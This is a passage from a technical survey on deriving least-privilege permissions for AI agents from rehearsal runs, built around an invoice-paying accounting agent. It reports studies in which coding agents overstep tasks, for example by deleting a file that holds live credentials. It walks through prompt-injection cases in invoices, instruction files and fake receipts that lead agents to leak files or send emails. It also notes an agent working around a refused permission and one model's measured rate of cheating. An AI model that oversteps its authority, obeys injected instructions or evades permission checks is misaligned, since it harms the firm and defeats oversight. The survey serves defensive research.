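Handrick and colleagues did count false alarms. Of the 1,181 copies that did not qualify as malware, 220 (19%) made a sensitive call that had not appeared in tests of the original. This is the closest figure in these studies to a rate of under-grants, but it is only a rough guide because the copies differ from the originals and may contain new functions.

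### Variation between runs of the same agent

An ordinary program usually does the same thing when it gets the same input in the same state. A tester may struggle to find all its possible paths, but those paths don't change until someone changes the code. A language model normally chooses its words partly at random (sampling), so an agent can take different steps each time it processes the same twelve invoices. Its steps also depend on the wording of the instructions, the version of the model, and whatever it reads along the way. For example, an email from a supplier may lead it to look up an order it would otherwise have ignored.

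*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) measured how much an agent's tool calls vary when it repeats a task. Six models did each of 19 office tasks, such as finding an email and scheduling a meeting with its sender, ten times with simulated tools, which gave 1,140 traces. The average consistency score was 0.87, where 1 means every run called the same tools in the same order. Ten runs of a task produced between 1.6 and 3.3 different tool sequences on average, depending on the model. The details of the calls, such as search terms and dates, varied more, with an average overlap of 0.69.

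Yagubyan found no significant link between varying details and failure, since "Alice" and "alice" find the same contact. But a permission that allowed only the exact text "Alice" would block "alice". Vague instructions made the details less consistent, with an overlap of 0.52 for requests like "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow" and 0.72 for clearer tasks. Writing a precise task description is therefore an easy way to make a rehearsal more representative. The simulated tools always gave the same answer to the same request, but real tools may add variation.

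The models in that study are old by now, but better models are not necessarily much more consistent. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models released over about two years. The models became much more capable over that period, but their reliability scores, which include how similar an agent's paths are from run to run, improved only slightly.

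Turning down the randomness doesn't solve the problem either. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) analyses 60,000 runs of coding agents on a standard set of software problems. Success rates still varied between runs at temperature 0, which is supposed to make a model pick the most likely word every time. Runs often diverged within the first few percent of the text and ended up with different strategies.

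In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had coding agents improve a program that predicts flight delays. They ran six combinations of agent and model 52 times each, and the quality of the result varied more between identical runs than between the averages of the six combinations. In 10 of the 312 runs (3.2%), the agent's code broke the rules about how it could use the data. If a single agent broke the rules at that rate, someone who watched one rehearsal before approving it would have a 97% chance of seeing no violation, and someone who watched 60 would still have a 14% chance.

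A learning period provides more runs, but what they show about one kind of job may not apply to another. *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents* (Banerjee, 2026) examined about 9,000 runs of six agents and found that some behaved similarly each time they repeated a task but had no stable strategy across different tasks. In AgentGuardian's case, even 60 staging runs did not include every legitimate order of tool use.

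Sixty rehearsals are therefore probably enough to find most of the common needs of a narrow, well-described job. They cannot guarantee that the real run will stay within the permissions granted, and a single rehearsal gives far less assurance. A firm therefore has to decide in advance what happens when the agent asks for a permission it doesn't have.

### Responses to a missing permission

Suppose the agent has paid seven of the twelve suppliers when it finds a credit note that arrived that morning. It tries to edit the ledger, but the software blocks the change.

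The firm can have the job stop there. This is the safest response, but it leaves five suppliers unpaid, and whoever resumes the job must know which seven payments went through. To stop the job, the software has to end the run rather than only return an error. Wan and colleagues' sandboxes return an error to the program in normal use, and a database that receives one will usually just report a failure. But an agent reads the error and chooses its next step, so it may look for a way around the refusal, such as subtracting the credit from the payment without recording it.

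One of Boxmate's two sandboxes can also answer a forbidden request with fake data. An app that requests the contacts without good reason could get an invented list and keep running. Faking the ledger's response would do serious harm, because the agent would wrongly tell the firm it had recorded the credit.

Asking a person lets the job continue after a short delay, and the question is about one concrete action. This works if questions are rare, as they were under Boxmate's coarser policy. But the person has to answer while the job is half finished, when it's easiest to say yes. Boxmate also saves the answer and applies it to all later calls of the same type, so a quick decision about one credit note would become a permanent permission to edit the ledger.

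A new rehearsal takes longer but reveals more than the refused call, which shows only the first permission the agent lacked. After editing the ledger, the agent may also need to email the supplier's accounts department, which isn't on the list of addresses. A rehearsal with the credit note in the folder would show both needs. It has to start from the current state, with seven suppliers already paid, or the agent will rehearse paying them again. The agent may take another route the next time, so the second grant can also be too narrow.

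The last option is to widen the grant automatically whenever the software refuses something. This is the most convenient option but also the worst, because a refusal may mean either that the rehearsal missed a real need or that the grant has just stopped an attack. Automatic widening adds the permission in both cases, so an attacker whose hidden instruction fails the first time only has to try again.

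Even without attackers, repeated widening defeats the purpose of the grant. Suppose the accounting job has 40 unusual needs, each of which comes up in 5% of months, so an average month involves two of them. If the firm permanently adds every missing permission it discovers, the grant will cover about 18 of the 40 needs after one year and about 34 after three. Each addition was reasonable when the firm made it, but the result is close to the broad, permanent role that task-based permissions were meant to replace.

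Exceptions that lapse at the end of the job avoid this, but they lead to about two questions every month. The firm could also remove permissions that have gone unused for a year, which would keep the number at about 18 in this example. For the credit note, the best choice is probably a one-off exception for that ledger entry. If the agent requests a new tool, or access to a system it has never used, the firm should rehearse again.

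### Changes to the model or the tools

A grant can also go out of date. Jamrozik advises mining an app's sandbox again after each major update that needs new resources. In tests of two versions of Snapchat, the newer one made seven sensitive calls that had not appeared in the older one, including one that read the user's phone number. Someone who kept the old sandbox would have had to confirm access in four situations. Jamrozik counts these confirmations as an advantage because the user learns what the update has changed.

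Agents can change with less warning. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka used fixed agent versions and model names, but they point out that the provider of a hosted model can change what runs behind the name at any time. A grant should therefore specify the model, instructions and tools used in rehearsal, and expire when any of them changes. It also needs an end date, because the firm may never hear about the provider's change. Such changes matter most after a learning period, because with one rehearsal per task, only a change between the rehearsal and the end of the real run can do harm.

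The old traces are still partly useful after a change of model. Suppliers will keep sending credit notes whichever model reads them, so the firm still knows that the job sometimes involves one. But it no longer knows how the agent will handle it. The old model may have entered the credit in the ledger, while the new one may register it with the payment service. The firm has to start counting rehearsals from zero again for needs that depend on how the agent does the job.

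## Does using something in rehearsal show that the task requires it?

A rehearsal can include things the task doesn't need, as well as leave out things it does. Suppose the accounting agent opens the payroll folder while rehearsing the November invoices, perhaps because it is looking for bank details and the folder is next to the ledger. It reads the salary file, finds nothing useful, and then pays all twelve suppliers correctly. The trace now includes the salary file, so a rule that grants access to whatever the agent used will let it read the file again.

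### Used, needed and allowed

The permissions the agent used, those the task needs, and those the firm is entitled and willing to grant are three different sets. The trace records only the permissions the agent used. The table shows some of the ways the three sets can differ.

| Action | Used in rehearsal | Needed for the task | Allowed by the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the November invoices | Yes | Yes | Yes |
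| Open the payroll folder | Yes | No | No |
| Read last year's invoices to compare prices | Yes | No | Yes |
| Enter a credit note in the ledger | No | In some months | Yes |
| Pay an invoice that the firm disputes | Yes | Yes, as the task is worded | No |

In the last row the agent did nothing wrong, because it had instructions to pay every November invoice and nobody told it about the dispute. Whoever gives an agent access must also be entitled to give it, as well as willing. The finance manager may not mind if the agent reads the salary file, but may have no right to let it.

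*CreepScope* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) similarly separates the authority a step requires from what someone has granted, what the agent can reach, and what it exercises.

### How a lapse becomes a permission

The agent did no harm by opening the payroll folder in rehearsal, because it was reading a copy and couldn't send anything out. The real grant would let it read the salary file and email twelve suppliers. A dishonest supplier could then hide an instruction in its next invoice telling the agent to attach the salary file to the payment notice. The software would allow this, because the grant covers both reading the file and emailing the supplier.

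*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* describes this as a general problem with broad grants, which leave spare authority that an injected instruction can use. It cites a reported case in which an instruction in a public code repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish them.

An instruction that is already in the folder during the rehearsal can get the attacker's details into the grant. If it also makes the agent open the salary file during the rehearsal, the same attack succeeds in the real run. A fixed policy that excluded payroll would have stopped it, so the rehearsal makes things worse in this case. Agents do follow such instructions, and *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) cites attack success rates of up to 84% against production coding editors.

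### How often agents exceed their task

In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how often coding agents do more than the user asked when nobody is attacking them. They built 500 scenarios around ordinary requests that an agent can complete without overstepping. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder of five files. Two are rubbish, two belong to the project, and the last looks old but holds the only copy of the credentials for a live system. Three of the four agents in the paper's illustration deleted that last file.

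Each scenario contains traps, which are automatic checks for particular out-of-bounds actions. To make sure that an agent's caution affected how many traps it set off, the researchers ran three scripted agents through each scenario and kept the scenario only if the cautious agent set off fewer traps than the aggressive one. They logged shell commands and internal tool calls, and compared the files before and after each run.

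The full experiment had about 7,500 runs. These are the shares of runs in which the agent overstepped, for the three models that the researchers tried in all four agent products:

| Agent product | Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax M2.7 | GLM-4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% |

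The software around the model greatly affects how often it oversteps. Sonnet 4.6 overstepped 25 times as often in Claude Code as in OpenHands, which asks before it continues. If a firm switches off such questions so that rehearsals can run unattended, its traces will probably contain more overstepping.

The average over all combinations was 10.8%. The rate in ordinary work should be lower, since the scenarios were designed to bring the behaviour out. When people checked 50 runs, about a quarter of those the automatic judge had flagged were false alarms, all from one type of scenario. A follow-up, *SNARE* (2026), also used scenarios designed to bring the behaviour out and reports a rate of 19.51% over 10,000 runs.

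Stating the limits in the prompt helps, but it is unclear how much. In a pilot with 76 scenarios, Qu and colleagues removed the passage that told the agent what it was authorised to do, and one model's rate in Claude Code rose from 0% to 17.1%. In the larger and more varied set, the effect on the same model was only 2.6 percentage points. The firm should tell the agent to stay out of payroll, since doing so has no downside, but it shouldn't rely on that instruction.

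Lapses also complicate the case for more rehearsals. If an agent oversteps in 1% of runs, there is a 45% chance that at least one of 60 rehearsals contains a lapse. Extra runs reveal rare mistakes as well as rare needs, and a frequency threshold can't separate the two.

A temporary fault can have the same effect. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) examines agents that choose a more powerful tool when a weaker one would do. In the invoice example, the read-only ledger tool might time out once in rehearsal, and the agent might open the ledger with the editing tool instead. A grant based on that trace would let the agent change the ledger.

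### Teaching models to use less

It would help if models could judge for themselves what a task needs. *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* (Yan, Weng and colleagues, 2026) tests this with AuthBench, a set of 120 terminal tasks. The model sees the instruction and the environment, and writes a policy stating which files the agent may read, write or execute. People reviewed the correct permissions, and automatic checks test whether the task and various attacks succeed under the model's policy.

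Frontier models set permissions that were either too broad or too tight, and more time to reason only made each model more consistent in its own kind of mistake. A two-stage procedure worked better. The model first simulates the task, without running it, to list everything it may need, and then audits each entry. This raised success on sensitive tasks by up to 15.8% for models that had been too strict, and reduced successful attacks for every model tested. An actual rehearsal could replace the simulation, but its trace would need the same audit.

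*Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* instead trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, to use less authority. Software scored each action from 0 to 1 on six dimensions: changing data, executing code, reaching outside the environment, reading secrets, breadth of effect, and persistence. It did this before the action and again from the observed effects, and kept the higher score. Every task had a set of sufficient levels, and the excess on each dimension was

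excess = max(highest level in the run − sufficient level for the task, 0).

In the invoice job, opening the salary file would raise the score for secrets above what the task needs, so the run would earn a lower reward even though all twelve payments were correct.

After training on 1,500 tasks, the model completed 98.48% of 2,896 test runs without exceeding its authority, up from 64.36%. Most of that gain came from finishing more tasks. The share of runs that succeeded but used excess authority fell from 4.56% to 0.79%. These figures come from the best of three training attempts, and the test tasks used the same environment as the training tasks.

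On an outside benchmark of 544 scenarios about choosing between weaker and stronger tools, training barely changed the rate of over-privileged choices under the default prompt (45.2% before, 45.0% after). Training on another 400 tasks, half of them modelled on that benchmark, lowered the rate to 38.1%, or 26.7% when the prompt explicitly told the agent to use low privileges. The paper concludes that such training should complement permission checks, not replace them. That seems right, because a better-trained agent would leave fewer lapses in the trace, but the firm still couldn't assume that the task required everything in it.

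### Removing one permission at a time

The direct way to find out whether a task needs a permission is to try the task again without it. *Aletheia* does this with the project instruction files that coding agents read. These files normally describe how to build and test the software, but an attacker can add requests to them. In the paper's main example, the user wants the agent to rename a function, and the instruction file also contains a request to upload an archive to another computer.

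A language model first translates the file's requests into separate permissions. The upload needs permission to read the archive, run the transfer program and connect to the other computer. For each permission, the system then makes the comparison described earlier, showing the agent the original instructions every time. If the resulting program passes the tests both with and without a permission, the system flags that permission as unnecessary.

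There is one more condition, which is that the removal must really reduce access. Removing permission to read one file changes nothing if the agent may still read the whole folder. In symbols, where Y is the result with all permissions, Y₋ₚ the result without permission p, and A the set of actions that a sandbox allows,

unnecessary(p) ⇔ pass(Y) ∧ pass(Y₋ₚ) ∧ A(without p) ⊊ A(full).

The symbol ⊊ means that the set on the left is strictly smaller and lies within the one on the right.

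The system flagged all 314 malicious instruction files in the test and 3 of 85 benign ones. Checking a benign file took 44 seconds and cost $0.22 on average. The evaluation used only one model, GPT-5.5, and one task, renaming a function. That task needs almost nothing beyond editing a file, so it's about the easiest case for showing that an upload is unnecessary. The system can also flag a benign file because it calls for something that the rehearsed task doesn't need but other tasks in the project do.

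These permissions came from written requests, but the method should also work for permissions taken from a trace. The invoice rehearsal used 26 permissions, and access to the payroll folder brings the total to 27. Testing them takes 28 runs, one with everything allowed and one with each permission removed. When the firm removes access to payroll, the agent still pays the twelve suppliers, so the firm can leave that permission out. When it removes permission to pay Acme, Acme's payment is missing and the test fails.

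A failed run is weaker evidence than a successful one, because the agent may have failed for some other reason. If it completes only 70% of its runs with full access, about three in ten unnecessary permissions will look necessary after a single run without each one. Repeating the failed runs would help, but it would cost more. Models also differ in how well they cope with restrictions. *Permission Denied* (2026) tested 12 coding agents under increasingly strict security policies and found that the effects on performance and cost varied by model.

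### Two ways to read the ledger

Suppose the agent can read the ledger through the accounting service or in an exported file, and had access to both in rehearsal.

| Accounting service | Exported file | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed | Allowed | Agent pays the suppliers |
| Removed | Allowed | Agent pays the suppliers |
| Allowed | Removed | Agent pays the suppliers |
| Removed | Removed | Agent has no bank details and fails |

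When either of two permissions is enough for a job, each appears unnecessary when tested separately. If the firm then removes both, the job fails. *Aletheia* acknowledges this limit with an example of two editing tools that can each do the job alone.

The firm can avoid the problem by removing permissions cumulatively. Once it finds that the agent can do without the accounting service, it leaves the service out and tests removing the exported file next. The job now fails, so the firm keeps the file. This takes no more runs than separate testing, and if the test results are reliable, the firm ends up with a minimal grant, meaning it can't remove anything else without breaking the task. But the result depends on the order. If the firm had started with the file, it would have kept the service instead. Trying every combination of 27 permissions would take more than 134 million runs.

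So a task can have several minimal grants, and none of them has to be the smallest in every respect. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, checked how common this is using Microsoft's and Google's tables of the permissions that authorise each operation in their online services. Between 29.8% and 33.3% of the Microsoft tasks, depending on the type of access, and 3.2% of the Google tasks had at least two minimal grants, neither containing the other. Xu built the tasks from the structure of the tables, so the rates for real agents' work may differ.

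One example task reads project information in BigQuery, Google's data analysis service. The BigQuery permission covers 286 operations, 144 of which change something. A general read-only permission is also enough for the task. It covers 565 operations, but by Xu's count only 61 of them change anything. The better choice depends on whether the user worries more about leaks or about damage.

A trace shows only the route the agent happened to take, which may be the worse one. When Xu asked six frontier models to choose the grant with the least extra authority from a list, they chose a minimal one 99.0% of the time. But in 22.1% of decisions, another option was at least as good on all four measures of risk and better on one. Xu recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the grant. In the invoice example, the accounting service might let the firm restrict the agent to suppliers' bank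 details, while the exported file contains everything and may be out of date.

### What the acceptance tests leave out

A removal test is only as reliable as the check on the final result. If the firm checks the twelve payments but forgets the emails, permission to send email will look unnecessary. This mistake is easy to notice because suppliers will ask where their notices are.

Permissions that exist for safety are harder to test. Suppose the firm removes all access to the ledger, and the agent copies the bank details from the invoices instead. All the November invoices are genuine, so the payments are correct and the agent passes the test. But without the ledger, the agent can't notice when an invoice gives the wrong bank account, so the firm has less protection against fraud. The test should include a false invoice that the agent has to reject.

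The tests must also be independent of the instructions being examined. *Aletheia* requires this because a malicious file could otherwise declare the upload part of the task, and the test would then treat the upload as necessary. Even independent tests can miss a lot. In *Building to the Test* (2026), two coding agents rebuilt a software component under 222 hidden tests, and the paper warns that a passing score may not show whether the agent delivered what the user requested.

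### Ceilings

Removal tests address what the task needs, but they can't establish what the firm is willing to allow. That calls for a ceiling, and the basic rule is simple: the firm grants only what the agent used and the ceiling independently allows. If U is the set of actions in the trace, g the generalisation rule and C the ceiling, then

grant = g(U) ∩ C,

where ∩ keeps only what is in both sets. The payroll folder is in the trace but not under the ceiling, so it drops out. Reading last year's invoices stays in, although the task doesn't need it, unless a removal test catches it.

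The ceiling has to be applied after the generalisation rule, because the rule can add things the agent never used in rehearsal. For example, AgentGuardian's loose file pattern would have accepted the salary file even if no staging run had opened it.

The ceiling should also come from people and records that neither the agent nor its documents can influence. *AgentBetta* (2026) applies this principle to an agent that adjusts its own configuration. Its controller may infer from past tasks that an operation would help, but it can add only operations from an externally defined set. Such a ceiling would also limit what an agent that knew it was rehearsing could gain by deliberately padding the trace.

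It is best to enforce the ceiling during the rehearsal too. Suppose the agent finds a bank account number in the payroll folder and uses it for a payment. If the firm removes payroll from the grant afterwards, the real run will have to take an unrehearsed route. If the software refuses access from the start, the agent has to look elsewhere, and the trace shows whether it succeeds. The software should still log the refusal, because an attempt to open payroll may be the first sign of a hidden instruction. If it is, the firm should find the document containing the instruction and rehearse again without that document.

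Somebody has to write the ceiling, but this takes less work than writing a full policy because it covers only what the accounting agent may ever touch, not what November's job requires. Mistakes are still likely. In *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, Noyan combined ceilings for each role with permissions chosen for each task and a list of forbidden combinations. The dataset has 600 invented office tasks, each labelled with the permissions it needs. Revising the tasks and the company policy together cut ceiling violations from 46 to 3. This suggests that a firm should check a new ceiling against realistic jobs before enforcing it, though Noyan points out that it doesn't prove the architecture works.

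### MiniScope's permission hierarchy

A ceiling needs units that a firm can understand, and many online services already have them. When somebody connects an app to a Google account, the app requests one or more scopes, each covering a set of operations. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) arranges these scopes in a hierarchy, placing scope A below scope B if B allows every operation that A allows. The names aren't a reliable guide, because some Google Calendar scopes with narrower-sounding names allow more operations.

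The agent submits a plan of the calls it wants to make, and the system looks for the cheapest set of scopes that covers them:

minimise Σ cost(v) · x(v), so that at least one chosen scope covers each call.

Here x(v) is 1 if the system chooses scope v and 0 if it doesn't, and the cost of a scope is the number of operations it allows. Picking the narrowest scope for each call separately wouldn't be enough, because scopes overlap. In Google Calendar, 24 of 37 operations can be reached by more than one path through the hierarchy.

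The user then approves or refuses any scope the agent doesn't yet have, and software checks each call. Zhu and colleagues describe a user who asks the agent to answer an email. The agent gets read-only access, opens the message and finds a planted instruction to delete it after replying. The new plan includes a deletion, so the system asks the user for full access to the mailbox. The user can refuse, but then the legitimate reply isn't sent either.

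The solver finds the smallest grant that covers the agent's plan, including any steps an attacker has added. It has no information about what the task requires. In this example, protection depends on the user noticing that answering an email shouldn't require full access. A firm could use the same hierarchy to limit permissions in advance, for instance by allowing the accounting agent to read and send mail but not delete it. The hierarchy suits this purpose because it comes from the services' public documentation, which a malicious invoice can't change.

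The same method can show where permissions are already too broad. Zhu and colleagues examined the connectors that link ChatGPT and Claude to other services, and found six that requested broader permissions than their advertised functions needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested permissions covering 50 operations when 32 would have been enough, and the extra permissions let it change and delete emails.

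### Harm below the ceiling

A ceiling can't stop an agent from misusing something the firm allows. Zhu and colleagues say their system has this limit and doesn't protect against a different call within the same scope or the same call with different details.

Suppose one of the November invoices is fake, and the agent pays £4,000 to the attacker's account in rehearsal. The ceiling allows any payment up to £10,000, so this payment goes into the grant. A more detailed ceiling would help, such as a list of approved bank accounts that the purchasing department maintains. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends setting limits on the tool, the details of each call, and how much data goes back to the model. But a list of approved accounts wouldn't stop the agent from overpaying a real supplier who adds £500 to a bill.

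Permitted actions can also be harmful in combination. The agent's job is to read the ledger and email the suppliers, and those two permissions are enough for it to send Acme a competitor's prices. The firm can't forbid this combination because the job requires it, although it could forbid one the job doesn't need, such as reading payroll and sending email.

Ending permissions early prevents some of the remaining misuse. Yu and colleagues tested this on a small model, Qwen2 7B, which had to read, draft, send and archive a message in a simulated mailbox. After sending the approved email, the agent received a fake delivery receipt containing an instruction to send another to an outside address. When the permission to send lasted until the end of the job, the agent sent the second email in all nine runs. When the permission ended with the sending step, the second email didn't go out in any of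 the three runs, and the agent still completed its task every time.

The software in that experiment had a perfect list of what each step needed. A trace can provide a rough list, but the agent may do things in a different order next time.

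## How closely does the simulated environment match the real one?

The agent may also act differently in the real run because the real system responds differently. Even if the agent stays within its task and every permission passes a removal test, the trace only shows what the job needed in the rehearsal environment. How well that predicts what the job will need in the real run depends on how closely the stand-ins for the bank, the ledger and the mail server match the real systems.

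### Four kinds of rehearsal environment

The options below run from the least realistic to the most.

| Environment | What it reproduces | What it costs | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| A language model that imagines each tool's reply | The format and usual behaviour of almost any tool | One model call per tool call | The firm's own records and rules, unless they are in the prompt |
| A hand-built mock service | The rules its programmer wrote into it | Programming, and updates whenever the real service changes | Rules the programmer didn't know about or left out |
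| A staging copy with test data | The real software, with invented records | A second installation of every system | Oddities in the real records, and the normal workload |
| A snapshot of the real system | Software and data as they were at one moment | Storage, and protection for a second set of confidential files | Anything outside the copied system, and anything that happens later |

A firm can take a snapshot only of systems it controls, such as its ledger and invoice folder. It cannot copy the bank, so even its best rehearsal combines a snapshot of the ledger with a mock of the payment service. The rehearsal is therefore least realistic for payments, where mistakes are hardest to undo. The firm could restore a damaged ledger from a backup, but it may never recover a payment sent to the wrong account.

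The suppliers who answer the agent's emails are also hard to simulate. A language model can play them, but *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) lists several differences between simulated and real people, including how polite and wordy they are and how they seek information. A simulated supplier might thank the agent for the payment notice when a real one would ask why the sum is £40 short.

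*ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a framework for testing agent safety in simulated environments, suggests testing in increasingly realistic stages. Testers would first add uncertainty and tool failures to the simulator, then use staging versions of real applications, and finally try limited, monitored work in the real system, with a person approving anything consequential. For the accounting agent, the last stage could mean paying one small invoice for real before the other eleven, which would reveal more about the bank than repeated runs against the mock.

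### Four kinds of fidelity gap

A fidelity gap can make the grant too narrow or too broad. The invoice job could run into all of these:

| Kind of gap | In rehearsal | In the real run | Effect on the grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service behaviour | The mock payment service accepts every order | The bank holds payments above £3,000 for a second signature | Under-grant: the agent can't ask the finance director to sign |
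| Data | The test ledger has its bank details blanked out for privacy, so the agent looks them up in the contracts folder | The ledger contains the details | Over-grant: the agent can read every contract |
| Timing and scale | Each payment goes through at once | Confirmation takes ten minutes | Under-grant: the agent can't look up the status of a payment |
| Meaning of a permission | "Manage payments" covers creating payments | The same permission also covers cancelling them and changing standing orders | Over-grant: the agent can stop the firm's rent payment |

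If the real system requires access that the rehearsal didn't, the agent is granted too little. If the rehearsal contains an obstacle that the real system lacks, the agent works around it, and the grant includes the permissions it used to do so. When a permission means different things in the two systems, the grant can be too broad or too narrow.

The firm will soon notice where the agent has too little permission, because a large payment will get stuck, but it probably won't notice that the agent can read the contracts. As it uses the agent, the firm will therefore fix the gaps that delay its work much more reliably than the ones that weaken its security.

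### Language models that play the tools

The easiest rehearsal to set up needs only a second language model, which reads each tool call and writes the reply a real tool might give. This approach goes back to ToolEmu, a 2023 test of agent safety, and later researchers have reused both its method and its tasks. *SafeAgent* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025), for example, derived 50 risky scenarios from ToolEmu's 144 tasks and used GPT-4o to simulate the environment.

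Simulation is a sensible way to find out what kinds of mistakes an agent might make. A permission scheme needs the simulation to match the real environment more closely, because details of the trace go into the grant. *SafeSearch* (2025), which tests search agents in a similar way, warns that its results show how susceptible an agent is in a controlled simulation and do not directly estimate how often failures occur in real use.

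*EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) measured how accurately seven frontier language models simulate tools under favourable conditions. Each model received the tool's code, the complete state of the system before the call, and the call itself, and had to predict the tool's reply and every change to the stored data. The models got the final state right at least 99% of the time when the call changed nothing, but only 10% to 23% of the time when it changed something, or 19% to 25% with reasoning switched on.

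Accuracy was much lower for calls that changed more things. On a larger set of samples, it was between 53% and 81% for calls that changed one thing, and between 1% and 6% for calls that changed five. A single payment could easily change five things: the account balance, the list of payments, the status of the invoice, the total owed to the supplier and the activity log.

GPT-5.4 predicted the reply exactly in 76% of the state-changing calls, but the resulting state in only 23%. An agent in such a simulation may read "payment created", check the balance a few steps later, find it unchanged and start investigating. The trace then includes an investigation that the real job would not have required.

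Some models also refused valid calls for invented reasons. In one sample, the call added three wildlife sightings to a database. Three models rejected the sightings for supposedly invalid latitudes, such as 38.75. Another reported them as duplicates made within one minute of each other, although they were more than eleven days apart. The tool's code contained no rule that would have excluded them.

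These scores make the problem look somewhat worse than it is. A prediction counts as wrong if any stored value is off, including times taken from the computer's clock, which no model could predict. A permission scheme can still work with wrong timestamps. Predicting whether an action works at all matters much more, because that determines what the agent tries next.

Long, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Traces to Agentic Worlds*, compared simulated and real environments using a text game in which the agent finds household objects and puts them in the right place. The agent completed 93% of tasks in the real game and 97% when a language model with an ordinary prompt simulated the game. But when the researchers replayed the actions from the simulation in the real game, only 3% of the tasks succeeded.

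The paper's example shows how this can happen. The agent typed a "put" command, which the real game does not support (it uses "move"), and the simulator reported that the object was now in place. The rest of the simulation continued as if the object had been placed. If the agent made the same mistake in most tasks, this could account for much of the drop.

Replaying a fixed list of actions is a harsh test, since an agent in the real game would see the error and try something else. But if the simulated run determines the agent's permissions, the agent may not be able to recover, because it would be allowed to use "put", which does nothing, but not "move", which is needed for the job.

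### Newer models and better information

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), by the team behind the Qwen models, compared 16 models on 2,170 predictions of what a real environment would return. A language model scored each prediction against the real output for format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and quality. A model trained specially as a simulator had the best total score, 58.7 out of 100, and GPT-5.4 scored 58.3. Scores were lowest for factual accuracy. Web search was the hardest domain, with a best score of 37.8, presumably because the model has to invent pages it has never seen.

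Better models may not solve this quickly. Long and colleagues later ran four of the seven domains with the newer GPT-5.6 Sol and the same kind of prompt. Its scores ranged from 0.4 points below GPT-5.4's to 2.8 points above.

The simulator is inaccurate partly because it lacks information. Even the most capable model can't know that Acme changed banks in October unless someone puts that in the prompt. *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (2026) points out that the state of a realistic system may be too large to fit in the prompt, so a fixed selection leaves out relevant facts and includes irrelevant ones. *Qwen-AgentWorld* found that a simulator works much less well for training agents when it isn't given a detailed initial state.

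Long and colleagues got better results by giving the simulator a reference work on how the environment behaves, compiled from recordings of real sessions. The simulator is a second agent that consults this reference work and keeps a separate record of what has changed so far, while ordinary software checks each proposed change before accepting it. In the household game, with 40 recorded sessions to learn from, the agent completed 88% of tasks in the simulation and 85% when the researchers replayed its actions in the real game. In a game about science experiments, the improvement was smaller, from 45% to 60% on replay, compared with 85% for an agent that played the real game from the start.

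Having the agent imagine the results of its own actions would take even fewer resources. Chen and Chen (2026), in *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents*, tried this in the same household game, at 1,590 points where the agent had to choose between four actions. Showing three models the true result of each action raised the share of best choices by 8 to 11 percentage points. Showing them their own predictions changed that share by at most 1.2 points. The smallest model, Llama 8B, reported 86% of failed actions as successful.

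Over whole games, imagining results raised one model's success rate from 81% to 90%, even though about two thirds of the objects it expected to find were not there. Chen and Chen attribute the gain mainly to the agent reminding itself of what it already believed. Such reminders may improve decisions, but they are no use for deriving a grant, because an agent that wrongly believes the bank needs no second signature won't ask for one when it plays the bank. The firm should at least use a different model to simulate the tools. In the same experiment, predictions written by a larger model improved Llama 8B's choices by 5 points.

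### Mocks built from recordings

Recordings of real traffic also improve hand-built mocks. *MCP-Persona* (2026) built mocks of 14 tools from the office platform Lark and compared them with 50 recorded sessions, half of which had failed. A mock based only on the official documentation returned generic error messages, while one based on the tools' observed behaviour reproduced the server's own error codes and formats. Agents often choose their next step by reading an error message, so the difference affects which permissions end up in the trace. The failed sessions are useful because documentation tends to describe what happens when everything works.

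A simpler method is to play the recordings back. *Firefly* (2026) stores the replies of real services and returns the stored reply when the agent makes an equivalent call. If the call differs only in a minor detail, a language model adapts a stored reply, and if the call is new, the agent gets an error. In the evaluation, 78.9% of the replies that reached the agent were exact copies of real ones. The errors are a weakness because the real service might have accepted the call, and the agent has to find another way, which may need permissions the job doesn't require. Stored replies also go out of date when the real data changes, as stock prices do.

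Even an AI developer with full access to its own systems has trouble matching a simulated environment to the real one. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) took real conversations with an older model and had a new model write the next reply, to predict how often the new model would misbehave after release. The predictions were informative overall. In the worst case, they expected one kind of cheating by GPT-5.4 in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies and found it in 35.2, about 21 times as many.

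Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, such as tools that did not track their state properly. Without those differences, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. Simulations based on real conversations were also harder for the models to recognise as tests than traditional evaluations were. Tools were difficult to simulate realistically when their use depended on outside state, although simulated tools showed promise even for agents working inside the company. An accounting agent depends on outside state at almost every step, because the replies it reads come from the ledger, the bank and the mail server.

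A firm can check its own mock in much the same way as *MCP-Persona* did. It can send the mock October's recorded calls to the bank, including the ones that failed, and compare the mock's replies with the bank's. It needs to repeat this whenever the bank changes its service. *Quo Vadis, World Modeling?* (2026), an overview of such simulators, says that confidently wrong ones can be worse than none. This applies here too, because a permission backed by a rehearsal trace looks better founded than a guess, even when the mock was wrong.

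### Dry runs in infrastructure tools

Cloud administrators have long had tools with a built-in preview. These previews are far more precise than a language model's predictions because the tool itself computes what it would do, but they are still incomplete.

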